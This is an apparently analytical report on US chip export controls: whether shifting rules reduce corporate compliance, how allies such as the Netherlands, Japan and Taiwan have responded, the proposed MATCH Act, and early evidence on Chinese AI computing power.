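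## Do shifting rules make companies less willing to comply?

BIS relies on companies for much of its checking. For example, Nvidia cut off Megaspeed long before BIS listed it. Critics of recent policy argue that companies will check less if they expect the rules to change or expect BIS not to enforce them.

### The argument and the conduct it predicts

The argument has four steps:

1. Complying costs a company money now, in lost sales, staff and paperwork.
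2. Doing more than the legal minimum pays off only if the company expects the rule to last, expects BIS to enforce it, and expects competitors to face the same limits.
3. Policy reversals and weak enforcement lower those expectations.
4. Companies therefore do less.

Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued in 2026 that companies are left uncertain and the strategy is less credible because the White House and Congress disagree about whether denying China chips is feasible. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry that has replaced earlier bipartisan agreement.

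The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, makes the case from the industry's side. Its *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* says repeated reversals have left chip companies with "no predictable policy to plan against". Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* adds that the government penalized Nvidia for designing the H20 to comply and then changed the rules. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association as donors, all of which have sales or members' sales at stake. It also lists Anthropic, which has supported strict controls.

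These writers argue from companies' incentives and do not measure what companies did. "Doing less" can also mean several things, most of them legal, and doubt about a rule's future should affect each differently.

| Conduct | Legal? | Likely effect of doubt that the rule will last |
|---|---|---|
| Selling without a required license | No | Small, because the company stays liable after the rule ends |
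| Designing products just under the limit | Yes | Fewer such products, because there is less time to earn back the design cost |
| Checking customers lightly | Often, unless the company ignores warning signs | Lighter checks |
| Lobbying | Yes | More, because a reversal looks achievable |
| Putting off preparations | Yes, until the rule takes effect | More, because the rule may never take effect |

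### Ten years or two

Suppose a rule has the same chance of surviving each year. Its average life, counting the year in which it ends, is:

average life in years = 1 ÷ (1 − chance of surviving each year)

A rule with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year lasts ten years on average, while one with a 50 percent chance lasts two.

Suppose a chipmaker has two decisions to make (the amounts here are invented). The first is whether to spend $20 million on a system for tracing who ends up with the chips it sells through resellers. The system would save the company an average of $4 million a year in fines, investigations and lost business for as long as the rule lasts.

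The company also has a large Chinese customer that it may no longer supply. It can close the office that serves this customer, or keep the office open for $10 million a year until the rule ends, when the customer's business would be worth $60 million.

| | 90 percent chance each year | 50 percent chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of the rule | 10 years | 2 years |
| Savings from the $20 million tracing system | $40 million | $8 million |
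| Build the system? | Yes | No |
| Cost of waiting to regain the $60 million customer | $100 million | $20 million |
| Give up the customer? | Yes | No |

The tracing system just recovers its cost if the rule is expected to last five years, which implies an 80 percent chance of surviving each year. Discounting future savings at 10 percent a year reduces their value to about $22 million under the more durable rule and $7 million under the other, but changes neither decision.

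Weak enforcement has a similar effect. If the company thinks BIS is only half as likely to catch a violation, the system might save $2 million a year instead of $4 million. It would then only just repay its cost, even if the rule lasted ten years.

A company can legally wait until the rules let it sell to a customer again. But while it waits, it keeps its Chinese sales staff and its ties to the customer's engineers, and it has a strong reason to press for the rule's repeal.

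Competitors affect the second decision. If a foreign rival can still supply the customer and takes most of the business, the gain from waiting might shrink from $60 million to $15 million. The company would then give up the customer even under the less durable rule. China would still get the goods from the rival, even though the company complied fully.

### What complying has cost

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, before the government required a license for them. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, according to its results for that quarter. Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025) reports that Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s was smaller than the $5.5 billion it had first expected, but that the company projected another $8 billion in lost H20 sales for the following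 quarter.

Nvidia would have lost the sales under a steady ban too. But the rule change caused most of the $4.5 billion charge, because under a steady ban Nvidia would not have built up stock of a chip it could never sell.

Nvidia could afford the charge, which was about a tenth of that quarter's revenue of $44.1 billion. Its quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion by October 2026. A smaller supplier that depended on one product for China might not have recovered so easily.

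In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined a much wider group of companies. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organizations to the Entity List and two related lists, and used a commercial database to find those organizations' American suppliers. They then compared each affected supplier with similar-sized companies in the same industry that sold to China but not to the listed customers, from three years before a listing to three years after.

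The stock market results cover 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. The other results come from overlapping samples.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change |
|---|---|
| Share price, compared with what market movements would predict | −2.5 percent within 20 days |
| Market value of the average supplier | −$857 million |
| Revenue | −8.6 percent |
| Number of employees | −6.6 percent |
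| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers not on the lists | +50 to 75 percent |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | −60 to 68 percent |

The suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers in the United States or in allied countries. Banks also lent them less and charged them more. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing non-American suppliers earned more revenue. This supports the premise that companies lose business to competitors that the rules do not bind.

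Crosignani and colleagues multiply the average loss by the number of suppliers to get a total loss in market value of $130 billion. That figure measures what investors expected the listings to cost, which may differ from the profits that companies later lost. The sample also covers every industry, and most of the listings came before the October 2022 chip rules. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when BIS names a particular customer than of what happens when it bans sales of a class of chips to all of China.

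CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looks more closely at the chip industry and finds little sign of damage. It groups the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks by whether they told investors that the 2019 Huawei listing or the October 2022 rules had affected them, then compares their research and development (R&D) spending in the two years before and after each measure.

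After the Huawei listing, R&D rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. After the 2022 rules, it rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at the others. Patent filings grew by 21 percent at companies affected by the Huawei listing and 12 percent at the others. Patent data for the later period were not yet available because patent offices publish applications after 18 months.

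CSIS offers several possible explanations for the 2022 result, including government subsidies and the companies' large market shares. The AI boom is probably the most important. The companies most affected by the 2022 rules tend to make AI chips or the equipment for them, and demand for both surged soon after the rules appeared. Without the controls, their R&D might have grown by more than 68 percent.

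The study is still useful evidence against the worst predictions. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a possible "death spiral", in which lower sales lead to less research, worse products and still lower sales. Two years after the 2022 rules, the affected companies as a group had not entered such a spiral, and Crosignani and colleagues' finding on capital spending is consistent with this.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) gives much larger losses, but for a policy that the United States has not adopted. In its main scenario, American companies lose all their chip sales to China, about $77 billion a year at 2024 levels. ITIF assumes that they would keep spending the same share of revenue on R&D, so research falls in proportion:

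$77 billion × 17.7 percent ≈ $14 billion a year

In a smaller scenario, meant to represent Entity List restrictions, sales to China fall by 10 percent, and American companies lose about $8 billion in sales and a little over $1 billion in R&D.

The model also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign competitors are free to take over the lost sales, but the United States has relied heavily on that rule to prevent this. The model assumes a fixed link between sales and research too, so it cannot be used to test that link. ITIF's funders would benefit from the light controls it recommends, but these assumptions matter more to the result, and anyone can redo the calculation with different ones.

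### Do the costs themselves make the rules unstable?

In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, the law professors Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue that export controls keep changing because they have become so expensive for the companies they restrict. They describe the controls as a tax on the firms the United States relies on for its technological lead.

During the Cold War, those firms depended on the government. In 1960 it paid for 65 percent of American R&D, and businesses paid for 33 percent. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production. Companies therefore had little reason to oppose the government's limits on sales to the Soviet Union.

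By 2024 businesses paid for 75 percent of R&D and the federal government for 19 percent. Chinese orders accounted for more than 20 percent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. These companies now stand to lose more from controls and risk less by opposing them, so they lobby, and the government alternates between strict and loose rules.

Bloomfield and Gordon see two kinds of damage from shifting rules. China can buy advanced chips or use them remotely whenever the rules are loose, and American companies can't count on the steady sales that make long research projects worthwhile. The pair's most extreme example involves AI models rather than chips. In June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreigners, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic in effect had to shut the models off for everyone, and the government withdrew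 the controls 18 days later.

One objection to their account is that chipmakers already sell everything they can make, so losing China lowers prices but not output or research. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run but reply that companies plan research years ahead, and they cite economic evidence that larger markets lead firms to invest more in invention. The CSIS figures are consistent with their argument, because R&D can rise quickly and still be lower than it would have been with access to China.

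Their evidence on the size of the effect is weaker. They cite a Federal Reserve estimate that controls on chips cost companies more than $150 billion in market value. The February 2025 revision of the New York Fed study estimates the loss at $130 billion across all industries and finds no significant fall in capital spending.

Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for research in the affected industries, so that companies have less reason to oppose the controls. They see some merit in the complaint that this would give public money to some of the world's richest companies. The credits would have to be credible too, because a company that expects Congress to cancel them in two years would have good reason to keep lobbying.

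### What companies have done

The public record of serious violations does not fit the argument well. Cadence, Seagate and Applied Materials received large penalties for sales they made between 2015 and 2022, before the reversals of 2025 and 2026. Those reversals could not have influenced the sales, though doubts about enforcement may have.

Seagate's case also complicates the premise about competitors, because a rule that most competitors obey can make breaking it more profitable.

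It is too early to conclude that the reversals have had no effect on violations. BIS penalized Applied Materials about four years after the sales. At that pace, a company that began breaking the rules in 2025 might not appear in a public settlement until 2029.

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 while BIS was steadily tightening its limits on AI chips, so policy reversals did not cause companies to design chips that fall just within the limits. A stable limit may even encourage this, because a company can expect to sell such a chip for longer. Suppose a chip for China costs $500 million to develop and earns $200 million a year for as long as it stays legal. If it has a 90 percent chance of staying legal each year, it earns $2 billion on average. If the chance is 50 percent, it earns $400 million on average, and the company would do better not to develop it.

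ITIF is right that the H20 restriction hurt a company that had followed the published rules. But the risk of such changes also discourages companies from designing chips that comply with a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. BIS can't easily offer companies predictability without also giving them time to profit from chips designed to fall just under the control thresholds.

Doubts about enforcement should affect customer checks most, because the law gives companies a good deal of discretion over them and outsiders rarely see the results. The known cases are mixed. Supermicro's compliance staff insisted on seeing the servers that prosecutors say had already gone to China, while Nvidia reportedly undercounted Megaspeed's chips by 50,000. GAO found companies updating their compliance programs in 2024, before the reversals began. No one has published a comparable review since, so it is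 impossible to say whether companies have become less careful.

The evidence on lobbying is stronger. Trump reversed the H20 restriction after months of pressure from Jensen Huang, according to Bloomfield and Gordon. The chief executives of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026. Companies would lobby against expensive rules anyway, but a success like Nvidia's makes the next attempt look more worthwhile. Nvidia projected $8 billion in lost sales in one quarter, so raising the chance of a reversal by one percentage point would have been worth $80 million in expected revenue for that quarter alone.

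Huang's influence also shows how much a rule can depend on events that have little to do with chips, which makes the next rule harder for companies to predict. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the November rule the latest sign that the controversy around him was influencing policy.

Companies that waited to prepare for the Diffusion Rule also saved money, because BIS abandoned it two days before the main deadline. Those that had spent months preparing wasted much of the effort. This gives companies a reason to wait next time, but no study has measured how many do.

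### When uncertainty makes companies more cautious

A company may doubt whether a rule will last, or whether a particular sale would break it. The second doubt often leads the company to refuse the sale. Suppose a sale would bring in $1 million in profit, but there is a 5 percent chance that the customer will divert the goods and trigger an investigation that costs the company $30 million. The expected cost is $1.5 million, so the company turns the customer away, even though 95 percent of such customers are honest.

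Crosignani and colleagues found that after BIS listed a Chinese company, its American suppliers also ended more relationships with Chinese companies that BIS had not listed. They suggest that the suppliers feared further listings, or feared that these other customers would resell goods to the listed company and expose the suppliers to liability. This is the best available evidence that export controls lead companies to do more than the law requires.

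The study's percentages reflect small numbers, since affected suppliers ended an average of about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years. The database records when a relationship ended but not which side ended it, and some Chinese companies may have dropped American suppliers to protect themselves. The most important limit for the argument about reversals is that BIS was mainly adding companies to its lists in those years. The study therefore shows how suppliers behave when they expect tighter rules, but not how they behave when rules alternately tighten and loosen.

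A Census Bureau working paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), finds a similar spillover from the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected American companies exported less of the restricted goods to Russia, but also less of other products and less to other countries. They may have become more cautious, or the loss of income from Russia may have left them with less money to spend on selling elsewhere.

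Nvidia followed the same pattern in November 2026, when it halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and so went further than the new rule required. Morrison Foerster says the industry had generally anticipated some parts of the rule but not others. That may have made a complete halt seem safer than working out which sales were still legal. Nvidia has also stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and assumes no sales of data center AI processors there in its $130 billion revenue forecast for the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Beijing's import limits may explain the decisions on China, but not the halt in Southeast Asia.

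The two kinds of doubt can affect the same company at once. It might refuse a new customer in Malaysia because a mistake could be expensive, and decide against a $20 million tracing system because the rule might soon change. Refusing customers is a poor substitute for tracing chips because it turns away honest buyers and does nothing about chips already sold.

### Liability and the longer record

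A company that correctly predicts a rule's repeal can still face penalties for what it did before the repeal. In 2025, some exporters assumed that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries no longer needed a license. A year later, BIS said the requirement had never lapsed, so they could face penalties for any sales they had made without one. The threat of prison makes managers even less willing to take that risk.

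This is a strong reply to the claim that reversals encourage open violations. It is less convincing for customer checks, because the knowledge standard does not generally require a company to have the best possible system for spotting warning signs. Expectations about the rule's future matter most for checks that go beyond what the standard requires.

Companies also have reason to expect strict controls over the long run, even if particular rules change. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, though part of that could reflect changes in what the country sells. After two years in which the administration loosened several other controls, the November 2026 rule extended the chip controls to rented computing power, so a company that had closed its compliance department after the H200 decision would have had to rebuild it within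 the year.

The record can also tell a company which rules are likely to last. Suppose it thinks a new rule is equally likely to be one with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year or one with a 50 percent chance. After the rule has survived three years, the company should be 85 percent confident that it is the more durable kind:

0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.729 ÷ 0.854 ≈ 85 percent

The figure is 98 percent after seven years. Huawei has been on the Entity List for longer than that, across three presidential terms, so a supplier would be unwise to keep an office open in the hope that Huawei will be removed.

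The affiliates rule has no such record, because it was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it. It is due to return on January 10, 2027. A company that expects another extension can save money by not preparing, but if the extension doesn't come, the company will have to find out at once who owns each of its Chinese customers.

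## Do allied governments still go along?

A government deciding whether to match a US export control faces much the same uncertainty as a company deciding whether to prepare for one. If the Netherlands stops ASML from selling a machine to China, ASML loses the sale immediately, but the security benefit comes only if every other country that could supply a comparable machine also withholds it.

Suppose a Dutch control costs the country $1 billion a year. The Dutch government values the delay to China's chip industry at $2 billion a year, but gets it only if both the United States and Japan hold firm (these amounts are invented). The control is worthwhile if the chance that both hold is above 50 percent. If each is 80 percent likely to hold, the chance is 64 percent. If American policy becomes erratic and the US figure drops to 60 percent, the Dutch would do better to sell:

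80% × 60% = 48%

Export controls need the least coordination between allies where one country has a monopoly. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, so a Dutch ban on selling them works whatever Japan does. Companies in several countries make etching and deposition tools, so each government depends on the others to restrict sales too.

### Agreeing, having the power, and enforcing

An allied government can promise the United States that it will impose an export control without having the legal power to do so. It can also have that power but rarely carry out inspections, or pass no rule at all while its companies follow American law because they need American parts.

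The allies' own powers are much narrower than those of BIS. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that they can add chips and tools to their control lists, but that as of early 2025 none had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. None had publicly restricted Chinese chip and AI companies by name either, as BIS does with the Entity List. Their export controls don't stop their citizens from helping advanced Chinese fabs, though South Korea and Taiwan restrict some of this work through other laws.

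Most of these systems grew out of international agreements against the spread of weapons. The main agreement on dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires unanimity to add an item, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. An addition can take three years, and the founding document rules out targeting any particular country.

The narrower powers leave gaps that companies can use legally. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Because Japan had no rule covering foreign production, Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries.

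But CSIS says that a lack of legal authority cannot be the whole explanation, since the Dutch and Japanese governments both used existing law for their 2023 controls.

| Date | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Does not renew ASML's license to ship an EUV machine to China |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licenses for 23 types of chipmaking tool |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licenses for ASML's better DUV machines and some other tools |
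| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of two older DUV models, including the NXT:1980i |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Adds some measuring and inspection equipment |
| June 2025 | Taiwan | Puts Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers |
| July 2025 | Malaysia | Requires permits to export or transship American AI chips |

### The Netherlands and Japan

Japan and the Netherlands announced in March 2023 that they would follow the American controls of October 2022. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls this a political success because the controls were joint, imposed in peacetime, aimed at China and made outside the usual international agreements. She credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill President Biden had built by working closely with Europe and Japan on Russia.

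*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) quotes a former Biden official who gave a less friendly account. The official said the Netherlands agreed only "under significant duress", with American "hammers in the background". Both accounts can be true. The consultations helped the governments settle what to control, and the threat gave them a reason to reach an agreement.

Neither government copied the American rules. Both avoided naming China, and Reuters reported that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, so a Japanese company might get a license where an American one would expect a refusal. Japan also resisted when Washington wanted to restrict chipmaking chemicals, a major Japanese export to China.

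The allies' delay weakened the controls more than the wording of their rules did. Japan began enforcing its rule in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September. CSIS cites customs data showing that China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July of that year, mostly from Japan and the Netherlands, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

The Dutch decision of September 2024 had more to do with who controls sales of the NXT:1980i than with stopping them. BIS had claimed the right to license the machine for some Chinese fabs. The Dutch government took back that control by requiring its own license, but it could still approve the sales.

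### What ASML and Tokyo Electron sold to China

ASML's accounts show how much its Chinese business grew while the controls were tightening:

| Year | Sales to China | Share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |

China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also rose, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40 percent in each of the next two years.

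Most of this was legal, and some of it had little to do with the controls. ASML had a backlog of Chinese orders that it could fill when other customers delayed theirs in 2023. But the figures show that the 2023 agreement did not require either company to give up the Chinese market, which made the agreement much easier for their governments to accept.

China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen to about a fifth, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Chinese fabs had already stocked up, and the AI boom brought in orders from elsewhere.

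### South Korea and Taiwan

Lind and Mastanduno say that South Korean companies cut exports of advanced chips to China to comply with US rules, but that the government passed no matching controls. In December 2024 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to restrict Korean memory and chipmaking tools, though South Korea could be exempted if it adopted equivalent rules. Samsung complied, but only after rushing HBM shipments to China before the deadline.

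Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory plants in China, which gives Washington something to bargain with. BIS exempted these plants from the October 2022 tool controls for a year and then indefinitely. SK Hynix's chairman had said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." Lind and Mastanduno see the waivers as a choice to weaken the embargo to keep the coalition together.

In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the indefinite permissions, arguing that they put American companies at a disadvantage. It then granted licenses only for 2026, so the Korean companies must reapply each year. TSMC's plant in Nanjing also lost its indefinite permission and got an annual license. The change gives Washington more leverage over the companies, but they have also learned that the US can withdraw an indefinite permission after two years.

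Taiwan has gone further than the other allies. Allies generally don't restrict advanced chips for China as a whole, but CSIS describes Taiwan as a partial exception. Taiwan also limits what its citizens and firms can do for the Chinese chip industry. Its June 2025 listing of Huawei and SMIC is the closest any ally has come to copying the Entity List. Taiwan had its own reasons to act. China claims the island, and TSMC had been embarrassed eight months earlier when analysts found a die it had made in a Huawei processor.

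### Singapore and Malaysia

These two countries are not treaty allies of the United States, and Washington wants something different from them. They make few of the restricted goods, but many pass through their ports and data centers.

Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it won't let companies use deception to get around them. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the machines would end up. The police inquiry into Megaspeed also concerns false declarations. Under this approach, Singapore can prosecute a smuggler who signs a false form but not one who openly resells chips in breach of American rules alone.

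Malaysia's permit requirement of July 2025 comes closer to enforcing the American controls. Anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips must notify the government at least 30 days ahead. Malaysia announced the requirement a week after President Trump threatened it with a 25 percent tariff. The system works only if customs officers inspect shipments, and the server trade through Malaysia in 2026 suggests that many still got past them. In November BIS imposed a license requirement on both countries anyway.

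### What held the Cold War embargo together

The United States has coordinated export controls with its allies before, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which ran from 1949 to 1994. Its members met regularly in Paris to agree on what not to sell the Soviet bloc. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO, and it rested on an informal understanding rather than a treaty.

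Lind and Mastanduno argue that conditions for cooperation were better then in all but one respect:

| Condition | Under COCOM | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the technology | Concentrated among the United States and its allies | The same |
| Shared threat | Members belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union | Strong in the United States and Japan, weaker in Europe; South Korea and Taiwan fear provoking China |
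| Trade at stake | At most 10 percent of members' trade | China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Decisions | Applied to all members at once | Washington negotiates with each government separately |

Even so, a lot of restricted technology got past COCOM's controls. In 1987 American analysts traced unusually quiet Soviet submarine propellers to milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned one. Toshiba Machine had at first turned the Soviet buyers down, but agreed to sell after learning that French firms were selling them similar machines. France defended its own sale partly by saying that COCOM "did not work very well".

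So Toshiba, much like the Dutch government in the calculation above, held back only while it believed others would too. Congress responded by barring Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years, and Japan tightened its export law. These measures improved enforcement, but they came after the Soviet navy had its propellers.

American pressure could also backfire. In 1982 Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology to a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually a firm friend of the United States, said Britain had been "deeply wounded", and European governments told their companies to carry out the contracts.

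The comparison is an imperfect guide to chip controls. A chip factory needs constant supplies of parts and service from a handful of companies, so an embargo today can be applied at more points than one on milling machines could. China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. When the Netherlands moved closer to Washington, China's ambassador warned that this would not be "without consequences", and Beijing has told South Korean companies not to supply American military contractors with equipment containing Chinese rare earths.

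### The MATCH Act

Several members of Congress are no longer willing to wait for allies. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. Kim's office argues that American controls fail if foreign toolmakers don't face the same rules as American ones.

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would work to a timetable:

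- Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools and the Chinese facilities to be covered. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the facilities include everything run by Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and two other Chinese chipmakers, Hua Hong and YMTC.
- Within 150 days, they certify for each supplier country either that it has adopted matching controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security.
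- They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
- If diplomacy has failed, Commerce must extend American jurisdiction to that country's tools and refuse licenses to sell or service them.

Commerce could lift its controls if the ally later adopted equivalent ones, and would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules. The countrywide ban on sales to China would exempt existing plants owned by companies based outside China and similar countries, which should protect Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China.

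The bill calls a negotiated agreement with "positive incentives" the best path, but it sets out the threat in far more detail. It also directs diplomats to seek controls on "covered" equipment, but an ally meets the certification test only if it controls "all" chipmaking equipment. If "all" is deliberate, the bill would require much more than the Netherlands or Japan has ever considered.

The timetable could also repeat the mistake of 2023 by giving Chinese fabs time to stockpile. If the bill became law at the end of December, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027 and the extended one in late August, so fabs would have five to eight months to buy what they could. The bill requires officials to report on how they are preventing stockpiling, but only if they ask for the extension.

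Washington can credibly threaten allied toolmakers. ChinaTalk notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on American technology, and that the United States could fine them, seize their assets or cut off their supplies if they kept servicing restricted machines. The pipeline companies ignored such an order in 1982, but ASML could hardly do the same. Over a longer period, though, companies can remove American parts from their products. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where the American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005 as strict controls encouraged buyers to avoid American parts. Lithography machines would be much harder to redesign than satellites, but their makers have the same incentive.

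ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Morningstar, an investment research firm quoted in ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), estimated 5 to 7 billion euros but thought ASML could sell most of the machines to other customers. If Morningstar is right, the AI boom has made it unusually cheap for the Netherlands to give up Chinese sales, and Dutch objections must be about more than money.

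Beijing also objected in July, when lawmakers moved to put the MATCH Act and two other chip bills into the annual defense bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The outcome was still uncertain in December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the act too broad and said it might slip to 2027. On December 8 a senior House Republican released a defense bill containing three chip measures (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Dutch trade minister flew to Washington the next day to lobby against the MATCH Act, with a vote possible that week.

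### Have American reversals weakened allied compliance?

Two recent commentaries say that inconsistency and disputes in American policy have made it harder for allies to cooperate. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says it leaves the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the Trump administration's internal dispute over the H20 cast doubt on American resolve while allies were bearing uneven costs. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither commentary shows that any ally has done less as a result.

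Other governments mostly did not cooperate less when Washington backed away from its own rules. The clearest cases of delay and dilution date from 2023 and 2024, when Washington was steadily tightening them. Taiwan listed Huawei and Malaysia introduced its permits in the summer of 2025, just after BIS had abandoned the Diffusion Rule and while it was reversing itself on the H20. ASML's dependence on China fell in the same period. The Dutch restrictions stayed in place, and in December 2026 Prime Minister Rob Jetten cited existing rules as a reason the MATCH Act was unnecessary.

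Each of these cases has another explanation. Tariffs probably influenced Malaysia more than export policy did, and Taiwan had its own security to consider. So the record does not show that reversals are harmless, either. Without the reversals, allies might have adopted further controls that they considered only in private.

European leaders publicly object to Washington imposing rules on its own. Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely ill-advised". *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) collects similar remarks by the Dutch foreign minister and the EU's trade commissioner. People's Daily belongs to China's Communist Party, which has every reason to publicize the split, but IO+ reports the same position. Dutch ministers could also challenge the controls' credibility by asking why ASML should give up selling old lithography machines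 when Nvidia may sell H200s, but they have not made that argument in public.

COCOM offers better evidence that allies seek exceptions when Washington does. During the détente of the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, the United States asked for more and more exceptions to sell controlled goods. Other members followed, until COCOM was handling thousands of requests a year. American companies complained of "light switch" diplomacy, in which Washington turned trade on and off to reward or punish Moscow. The allies' requests followed Washington's, but détente also made all the members keener to trade, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

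The Nexperia case shows how a US reversal can leave an ally exposed to Chinese retaliation. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, belonged to a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule of September 2025 would have restricted it too. The same week, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia by order, citing mismanagement and the risk of losing its technology to China. The Hague denied acting under American pressure, but the rule had made Nexperia's ownership an urgent problem. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. Trump and Xi then reached a truce in which the Dutch had no part. Washington suspended the affiliates rule, and the Dutch suspended their order as well.

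Allies learned in June 2026 that they too could lose American technology, when the 18-day export restriction on Anthropic's newest models led the company to shut off those models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that allies should treat access to such models as something Washington can revoke at any time, negotiate guarantees, and keep openly downloadable models in reserve. Chinese companies now lead in making these downloadable models. Woodward and Rogoyski do not measure whether allied governments trust Washington less, and no ally is known to have loosened a chip control in response.

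## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have limited which chips Chinese companies can buy. With fewer good chips, China should have less computing power, which should hold back its models and limit what its companies and armed forces can do with AI. But the effect can weaken at each step. A developer that can't buy the best chips may buy a larger number of weaker ones, rent chips abroad, or find a way to train a good model with less computing power.

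### A China without controls

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. How much of that difference the controls caused depends on what share China would have had without them.

A lack of money would have limited China's chip purchases even without export controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage at Chinese labs to scarce capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. On the other hand, Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and the other places affected by the new limits had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its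 data center revenue.

The effect of the controls depends on what share of the world's new computing power China would have got without them, which nobody can observe. If it would have got 20 percent, the controls cut its share in half, to 10 percent. If a lack of money would have held China to 12 percent anyway, they cut it by only a sixth. The controls could also have widened the gap with the United States by increasing the American supply, because Nvidia could sell the chips China didn't get to American buyers.

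Gaps in the rules make the controls look weaker than a complete ban would have been. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from early 2026, estimates that Chinese companies had legally bought foreign chips with the computing power of about 460,000 H100s. About 86 percent of that came from the A800, H800, H20 and AMD's MI308X, all sold after October 2022 as compliant with the rules.

Part of China's present shortage of computing power results from Beijing's own decisions. The 600,000 licensed H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would add about a third to the computing power ChinaTalk counts inside China.

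The controls' effects are also delayed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. BIS had restricted the H800 in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released either model.

### How much computing power does China have?

Estimates of "China's" computing power can cover the chips located in China, the chips Chinese companies own, or the chips they use.

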